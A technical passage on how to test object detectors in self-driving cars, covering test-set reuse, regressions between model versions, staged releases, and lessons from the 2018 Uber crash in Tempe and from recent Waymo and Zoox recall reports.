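Average scores hide these differences. *Order Matters* (2026) reports average precision for four detectors, each trained three times on COCO with different random numbers. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.06 to 0.15 points, but a stable average doesn't show that a detector's three runs found the same objects.

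Repeating the whole test on stored recordings is therefore sensible, and it takes fairly little computing time. At ten frames a second, 30,000 encounters of ten seconds each contain 3 million frames. A computer that needs 0.05 seconds per frame would process them in under two days. New recordings are the expensive part of Koopman and Wagner's demand, and whether a tester needs them depends on what the developers have already learned from the old ones.

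### One cycle of fleet development

Suppose a fleet's detector has missed 20 people who were pushing bicycles across unlit roads. The developers search the archive, find 480 similar encounters, add all 500 to the training set and retrain. The new detector finds all 20 people. This is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because the detector may have memorised those cases. Keeping the 20 out of the training set is not enough if the developers keep adjusting the detector until it finds them, because they are then choosing a version that fits those cases.

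Some old failures would disappear even if the new model were no better. When Yan and colleagues retrained a smaller network on unchanged data, its error rate barely changed (from 30.24% to 30.29%), but 6.44% of the images changed from right to wrong. About 6.39% must therefore have changed from wrong to right. A tester who checked only the old failures would have found 21% of them fixed and missed the new errors, which slightly outnumbered the fixes.

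The developers should instead divide the 500 encounters by drive before retraining and keep about 100 for the test. If the new detector finds all 100 people, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such people. The original 20 are still useful, because if the new detector misses them again, the repair has failed.

The tester also has to check more than the repaired fault. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes driving models retrained on simulated situations close to failure. One model still completed its training track every time, but its success rate on another track fell from 70% to 57%. Retraining on situations generated by a different method improved the results on that track.

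### How repeated use wears out a test set

Developers can fit a detector to a test set without training on it, by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose they test 100 versions, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on the same 10,000 independent encounters. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. If they varied independently, the lowest would be about 0.75%. Real versions miss many of the same objects, so the effect would be smaller, but the chosen version will still tend to look better than it is.

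New recordings only partly solve this problem. A detector exactly at the tolerable limit has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test. If developers submit 20 such versions, each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the tester can allow each version only a 0.25% chance of passing, which raises the requirement from 29,960 to about 59,900 encounters per test.

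### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much accuracy these classifiers lost on new test sets, which they built by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave workers nearly the same instructions for selecting them. The table shows the accuracy of three networks on the original images and the 10,000 new ones.

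| Network | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images. The better networks generally lost less, which suggests that repeated use of the original test images didn't cause the drop. If it had, the later networks should have lost the most, because researchers developed them after many more rounds of tuning. Each point of accuracy gained on the original images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the networks' ranking hardly changed.

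Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the version whose images workers had selected about as often as the original ones, but 2.1 points higher for the version made of the images workers selected most often. A tester who replaces a test set should score both the old and the new detector on the new recordings, because otherwise a change in the difficulty of the recordings can be mistaken for a change in the detector.

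The results don't completely rule out that reuse makes a test set less reliable. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse could have inflated every network's score by about the same amount, which wouldn't have changed the ranking. Their new test sets also measure accuracy only to within about 1 percentage point. A detector's tolerable miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times smaller, so an effect too small to see in their study could still determine whether a detector passes.

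Nobody appears to have rebuilt a driving test set in the same way, so how much reuse inflates the scores of driving detectors is still unknown. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) found drastic losses when 3D detectors trained on one driving dataset were tested on cars in another. But the places, the sensors and the typical size of the cars also differed, so the losses don't measure the effect of reuse. The drop of 3 to 5 points that Simonelli and colleagues found between KITTI's validation and official test images may come partly from reuse and partly from differences between the scenes.

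### New misses behind a better average

Suppose an old and a new detector process the same 10,000 encounters.

| | New detector finds | New detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds | 9,660 | 40 | 9,700 |
| Old detector misses | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 9,780 | 220 | 10,000 |

Suppose a new detector misses 2.2% of the 10,000 objects in a test set, down from 3.0% for the old one. It finds 120 objects that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one found, a net gain of 80. If most of the 120 are parked cars and most of the 40 are children at the kerb, the new detector is more dangerous. The tester should run each version at the confidence threshold it will use in deployment, then inspect every new miss and sort the misses by slice.

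Engineers call this kind of new error a regression or a negative flip. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the number of these errors divided by the number of test examples, here 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. They also compare it with the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated, here 97% × 2.2%, or 2.1%. The detector therefore has about a fifth of the expected regressions. Their retrained ImageNet network had 30% of the expected regressions.

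A test with no regressions leaves some uncertainty. If the new detector finds everything the old one found in 10,000 encounters, the rate of new misses could still be as high as 0.03%, three times the limit used here.

*Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) describes a program that compares two detectors by sorting the labelled objects into those found by both, by only one, or by neither. In a comparison of two detectors on COCO, the one with lower average precision and recall still found objects that the other missed. The program doesn't compare false positives, so a tester has to count new ones separately.

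*Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) shows how a total can hide both gains and losses. It studies detectors that combine sensor data from several sources, such as different vehicles. Deleting some of the input made one detector miss certain objects and find others. When the data for the objects was restored, the detector found most of the missed objects again but lost some of the newly found ones, and the total number of correct detections stayed the same.

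A detector update can also disrupt software that has adapted to the old version. In some driving systems, the planner takes the perception network's internal numbers as input, and these change with retraining. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares three remedies: retraining everything downstream, fine-tuning it from its old weights, and adding a small component that translates the new numbers. Each remedy changes the driving software, so testers have to repeat the whole-system tests as well as the detector tests.

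### Training with fewer regressions

Developers can reduce regressions during training by penalising the new network when its output differs from the old one's. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, gives this penalty more weight on examples that the old network classified correctly, so it does less to push the new network towards the old one's mistakes. It cut the negative flip rate on ImageNet from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

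Averaging the output of many networks worked even better, with a rate of 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many weights, which are hard to fit into a car's computer. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains a single network to imitate such a group, so running it takes only as much computation as one network. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead mixes the old and new weights after training.

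NeuRecover changes only selected weights instead of retraining the network. It looks for examples that the network classified correctly at an earlier stage of training and later got wrong. It then adjusts weights that affect these examples, but not those that matter for examples the network had learned to classify correctly. When Tokui and colleagues used it to repair specific types of failure, fewer than 2% of the results regressed. In many cases, this was a tenth as many as after retraining.

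These experiments all used classifiers, which assign a class to a whole image or piece of text and don't have to find separate objects in a scene. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) came a little closer to driving in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, where they adapted NeuRecover to car images collected by Fujitsu and suppressed regressions for one chosen class. None of the methods guarantees that the network will not regress on new images, so a tester may find fewer failures but still has to do as much testing.

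### Whether more training data removes rare misses

Recent studies of how driving models improve with data offer only limited support for accepting a few regressions in the expectation that more data will steadily remove the remaining misses. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used up to 8,192 hours of driving to train models that plan a path directly from sensor data. It measured how far the end of the predicted path was from where the human driver went. It estimated that cutting this error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 3% cut would take 29,000. Its formulas had already proved slightly optimistic, so the real requirements may be higher.

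Lane changes improved more slowly than the other manoeuvres, and the improvement in turns began to level off at 8,192 hours. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that performance in simulated driving kept improving with more data and computing power. The paper hypothesises that its models need so much data partly because some kinds of driving are uncommon.

Choosing the additional data carefully seems to help more than collecting it at random. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and co-authors in which adding rare scenarios improved driving models more than adding randomly chosen ones. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' detector found large vehicles more reliably after training on tracks from a targeted search. If a randomly collected dataset contains 50 wheelchair users, doubling its size adds about 50 more, along with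 a huge number of ordinary scenes. A targeted search may find those 50 without adding the ordinary scenes.

The three scaling studies concern path prediction and planning, and their averages don't show how often a detector misses rare objects. Nor can we assume that training longer on the same data makes a detector better. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) evaluated a 3D detector after each of 15 passes through its training data, using PKL and another planner-based score. By both measures, versions from the middle of training were better for driving than the last one.

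### Sealed, rotating, partial and staged tests

With a sealed test set, an independent tester keeps the recordings and tells the developers only whether a version passed. As long as every version fails, the developers learn nothing that would help them tune the detector to these particular recordings. The tester can therefore use the same 59,900 encounters for up to 20 attempts, retiring them once a version passes, and the overall chance of passing a detector that exceeds the limit is no more than 5%.

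If development continues after a pass, each pass-or-fail answer can send it in one of two directions, so 20 answers allow for about a million versions (2²⁰). Covering all of them would take about 169,000 encounters, still far fewer than the total in 20 fresh sets of 59,900. Recht and colleagues mention a related method for competitions, the Ladder algorithm, which also limits what participants learn from the test set. But developers want to know why a version failed, and once the tester shows them the missed objects, those recordings belong with the validation data.

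A rotating test set, in which the tester replaces some of the recordings at each release, requires a predictable amount of new data. Replacing a quarter of 30,000 encounters takes 7,500 new ones, and the company can use the retired recordings for training. The tester can also compare results on the newest and oldest quarters. Suppose an earlier version of the detector, built before either quarter was in use, performs equally well on both. If the current version does much better on the old quarter, repeated testing has probably led developers to fit the detector to those recordings, which then no longer measure its performance reliably. Rotation also brings in new kinds of road user, which a fixed set would lack after a few years.

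Testing only the affected slices after retraining saves little, because nobody knows in advance which slices are affected, and replaying all of them takes little compute. Selection makes more sense for track tests and simulations. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Ali groups simulated roads by their shape and by how a lane-keeping system behaved on them, then runs selected examples from each group. This reduced testing effort by up to 89% and kept most of the scenarios that caused failures. However, the selection transferred only partly between driving models, and it leaves out too many failures to serve as a final safety test. Developers can use it to find faults early, then run the full set before release.

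Testers can also label far fewer objects by running the old and new detectors on unlabelled recordings that neither has trained on. In the example with 10,000 encounters, people would need to inspect only the 160 objects on which the detectors disagree, plus any new false alarms. They would not see the 180 shared misses, but the old detector's test already puts an upper limit on the rate of those. The new detector's miss rate can't exceed the old detector's miss rate plus the rate of new misses. If separate tests show that each of these two rates is at most 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, then the new detector misses at most 2 in 10,000, at 90% confidence. Testers still need as many encounters as before.

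Releasing a new version in stages limits the harm from regressions that none of these tests detect. The new version can first run in the background while the old one controls the car, then control a few cars, and finally the whole fleet. If 1,000 cars each drive an hour a day for 30 days without a dangerous miss, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous misses is below 1 in 10,000 hours. A trial of this size would expose a serious regression, but that bound is a thousand times less strict than the ten-million-hour target. Developers should also keep the old weights ready to reinstall, since the old test results still apply to them.

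## Comparing test results with failures on the road

A detector's failures on the road can show what its tests left out. But a collision doesn't prove that the detector failed, and a detector can miss people many times without a collision. An investigator therefore has to find out which part of the system went wrong before comparing a road failure with the test results.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

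The investigator starts with the raw sensor data and follows the object through each stage of the software.

| Question | Failure if the answer is no | Test that should have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object appear in any sensor's raw data? | not sensed | sensor range and blind-spot tests |
| Did the detector report it at the threshold used in the car? | not detected | miss rate per encounter |
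| Did it get a suitable class? | wrongly classified | recall for each class |
| Did it stay on the list of objects? | lost between frames | longest gap for each object |
| Did the car respond correctly and in time? | detected and handled badly | simulation and track tests of the whole car |

Answering the first question requires raw recordings, because the software's log contains only what the software reported. The investigator should also continue through the remaining questions after the first "no", since one crash can involve several failures.

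### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The table is based on the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

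| Seconds before impact | Assigned class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stays still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
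| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while driving at 44 mph (71 km/h), and tracked her until it hit her. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it changed its classification of her at least seven times.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to drive along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored all the earlier positions and usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. If the class then stayed the same for a little longer, it predicted that she would move along the next lane like ordinary traffic. Her positions over several seconds would have shown that she was walking across the road, but the software never used them together.

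A correct prediction at any time in the first 3.4 seconds after detection would have left enough time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, and the test car was still that far away about 2.2 seconds before the impact.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop in time within its braking limits. It then delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. The car was also not designed to brake at full force just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

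Before the crash, the car's software misclassified Herzberg, lost her path history each time it changed her class, and responded poorly to the emergency. A detector test that accepted any reported object would have counted this encounter as a success, while a test of pedestrian recall would have counted it as a miss. Herzberg was outside the car's lane until about 1.5 seconds before the impact, so the software needed the right class or a path history to predict that she would enter the lane. Testers can look for the same weakness by counting class changes in each encounter and checking whether the tracker keeps an object's history through them.

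The official cause of a crash may not include the detector. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. It also found that the software wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In the terms used for test data, this was a missing requirement as well as a classification error.

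Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This result is weak evidence of a general improvement, because the engineers already knew the details of that crash.

### Which recent cases were detector failures

When a company recalls vehicles in the United States, it files a Part 573 report with NHTSA. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update or new limits on where the cars may drive. The companies write these reports themselves, and in four of the five discussed here they left the field for the cause blank, although some explained it elsewhere in the report.

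| Case | Most likely type of failure | Detector failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, person lying beside the car, 2025 | lost between frames or not sensed | probably |
| Zoox, heavy smoke, 2026 | not detected | possibly |
| Waymo, closed motorway ramps in Phoenix, 2026 | signs not recognised | probably |
| Waymo, construction zones near San Francisco, 2026 | not recognised, handled badly, or both | unclear |
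| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | detected and handled badly | no |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | detected and handled badly | no |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, 2026 | hidden until late | no sign of one so far |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), submitted by the robotaxi company Zoox, describes the clearest case of a car losing track of a person. In May 2025, someone on an electric scooter ran into a stopped Zoox car in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then started to move, but did not touch the rider. Zoox explained that when its car is stopped or moving very slowly, it may drive off without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it.

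The form doesn't make clear whether the sensors could still see the rider. If they could not, the nuScenes scoring rule described earlier would hide the problem, because it excludes objects without a lidar or radar return. A tester should count people in the sensors' blind spots as misses, and include people lying down next to a stationary car in the test.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles and a single event. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and tried to steer away before stopping. Zoox wrote that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This wording covers both perception and planning, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the failure.

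Smoke also doesn't fit an ordinary detector test. It has no clear edges for a box, and most class lists leave it out, so a detector could have a low miss rate without ever reporting smoke. Smoke can hide the fire engines and people behind it, so a tester needs to check whether the car detects that its view is blocked, as well as how well it detects visible objects.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo's construction-zone recall of 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 events. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a motorway ramp as closed. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which suggests a perception failure. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction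 zone, or both.

A car can detect every cone and still not recognise that the cones close a lane. Average precision for cones does not measure this, so testers also have to check whether the car works out which lanes are open. The 13 events are weaker evidence than 13 independent encounters would be. Five of the Phoenix cars failed on one day and all seven of the others failed on another, and cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same site.

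Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem continued. In November 2026, it filed two more recalls over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and officers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California had just barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company had stopped using freeways nationwide.

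AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* attributes two more specific figures to the filings, 4,488 vehicles and 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The Straits Times gives neither figure, so both rest on a second-hand account until someone checks the filings. Both reports describe a collision in which a Waymo car lost sight of an officer whose directions it had followed. AutoSpies says the car had stopped as instructed but drove on once passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer. If so, the detector correctly stopped reporting an officer who was out of view, but the car's software should have retained the instruction.

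### When the car recognised the hazard

Waymo's flooded-road recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), shows why investigators should examine more than the detector. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and continued, so a lower miss rate for floodwater wouldn't have helped. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely, which narrowed the operational design domain but didn't improve how the cars responded to floodwater.

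The first school-bus recall also concerned a hazard the cars had recognised. In many US states, drivers must stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars stopped or slowed for the bus but then drove on too early. A long-standing feature made the cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, the software in some cars wrongly identified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove past it. Testing the detector alone after that update would not have revealed the problem.

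Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but its cars kept passing school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different cause for one later case. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus, as did five other vehicles. The query suggests that the software had detected the bus but had low confidence in its class or signals.

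In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, but citations cover only the violations that police or cameras record. The Austin case also shows that correcting one cause of a behaviour doesn't remove its other causes.

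### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before hitting her. The NTSB has confirmed from video that the car braked, but has not yet determined the cause of the collision.

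If Waymo's account is correct, the detector worked. To check it, investigators need the first frame in which any part of the child was visible and the time the detector first reported her. They also need to know what hid her. NHTSA describes a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary school*. In the NTSB's account, the child got out of the fifth vehicle and ran between it and the SUV ahead. Anyone who recreates the encounter on a track or in a simulator has to reproduce the gap between the two vehicles accurately, because it determines how early the car could have seen her.

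In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car was careful enough near a school at drop-off time. A small difference in speed could have mattered. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about the same distance as stopping from 15.9 mph (17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 15.9²). A car that started braking equally hard at the same point, but at just under 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching the child. The planner chooses the speed, so a perfect detector would not have changed it.

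### How fleets find misses that cause no crash

Companies can't watch all their recordings, so they search the logs for signs of trouble, such as:

- hard braking or a sudden swerve
- a safety driver or remote worker stepping in
- an object that first appears on the list at close range, although nothing was blocking the view
- an object that disappears from the list and returns
- an object that only one of several sensors reports

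People or an offline model then examine the raw recording around that moment, for example to measure how late the detector reported a pedestrian. Zoox's cars also have a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Waymo found its first known case of the 2025 school-bus fault through monitoring, without a crash or a citation. It identified the cause after noticing that such events had become more frequent.

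This kind of search depends on the car or a person reacting to something. Suppose a detector never reports a man in dark clothing at the edge of an unlit road, and he doesn't step out. The car drives past without braking, and the log contains no pedestrian. If the company deletes the raw recording, nobody can discover the miss later.

Keeping every recording is impractical. Six cameras like those in nuScenes produce about 1.1 terabytes an hour before compression. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week, which takes 80,000 hours at an average of 25 mph. If each car had six such cameras, the fleet would produce about 90,000 terabytes a week. Compression would reduce this greatly, but somebody would still have to search the recordings.

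A company can instead keep and label a random sample of driving data, chosen without regard to what the software reported. This can reveal frequent misses that leave no trace in the log, but it can't rule out rare ones. If 1,000 labeled hours contain no dangerous miss, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours.

Records from outside a company can show how much its own monitoring misses. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025), and the Austin school district documented 19 violations. Suppose bus cameras record 20 violations by a company's cars, and the company had already found 15 of them. Its monitoring then finds roughly 75%. If it finds violations equally often with and without bus cameras, the true total is probably about a third higher than its own count. When a detector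 misses a pedestrian entirely, there is usually no outside camera to compare with.

Where monitoring is reasonably complete, a tester can compare its results directly with the test results. Suppose a detector has passed a test for a limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians who step in front of the car. If the fleet drives 80,000 hours a week and has one such encounter per hour, a detector at the limit would average eight misses a week. If the misses are independent, it would have 16 or more in less than 1% of weeks. A week with 16 would therefore suggest that the road is harder than the test set, that the test labels are incomplete, or that the detector has changed. A week with no recorded misses would be reassuring only if the monitoring could detect misses when they occurred.

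### What crash rates show about a detector

According to NPR, Waymo claimed in December 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries. Analyses by the technology news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. According to NHTSA, the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. That provides a lot of evidence about injuries, but it is well short of the 275 million miles without a death that RAND calculated would be needed to compare death rates.

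These figures make it unlikely that Waymo's system often fails to respond to ordinary pedestrians, because such failures would probably have injured more people. They don't give a miss rate for the detector, because crash rates also depend on the car's speed and brakes, where the company allows it to drive, and how well other people avoid it. A cautious planner can keep the crash rate low even with a mediocre detector.

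Comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers have to use similar roads, times of day and definitions of a crash. Minor crashes are especially difficult to compare because human drivers don't report all of theirs. When the number of crashes is small, a percentage can look more precise than it is. If a fleet had five serious crashes where human drivers would have had 55, the reduction would be 91%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 97%, even if the human crash rate were known exactly.

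An overall rate can also hide a greater risk to one group of people. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 pedestrians over a certain distance, including one wheelchair user, and a robotaxi fleet injures eight over the same distance, including three wheelchair users. The fleet injures 92% fewer pedestrians but three times as many wheelchair users. With so few cases, the increase for wheelchair users could be due to chance.

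Crash rates also combine miles driven on different software versions. The school-bus fault reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo began correcting it on 5 November. At 2 million miles a week, the cars drove about 14 million miles in between, a small part of the more than 100 million on record. Even a serious new weakness in the detector could therefore be hard to see in the overall crash rate.

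Most of the failures in these recalls would not have appeared in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the 2025 school-bus fault or from the closed freeway lanes in November 2026, but NPR reports that NHTSA considered it highly likely that there had been earlier school-bus incidents. Investigators can learn more about a detector if companies publish near misses as well as crashes, with the software version and the stage at which the system failed.
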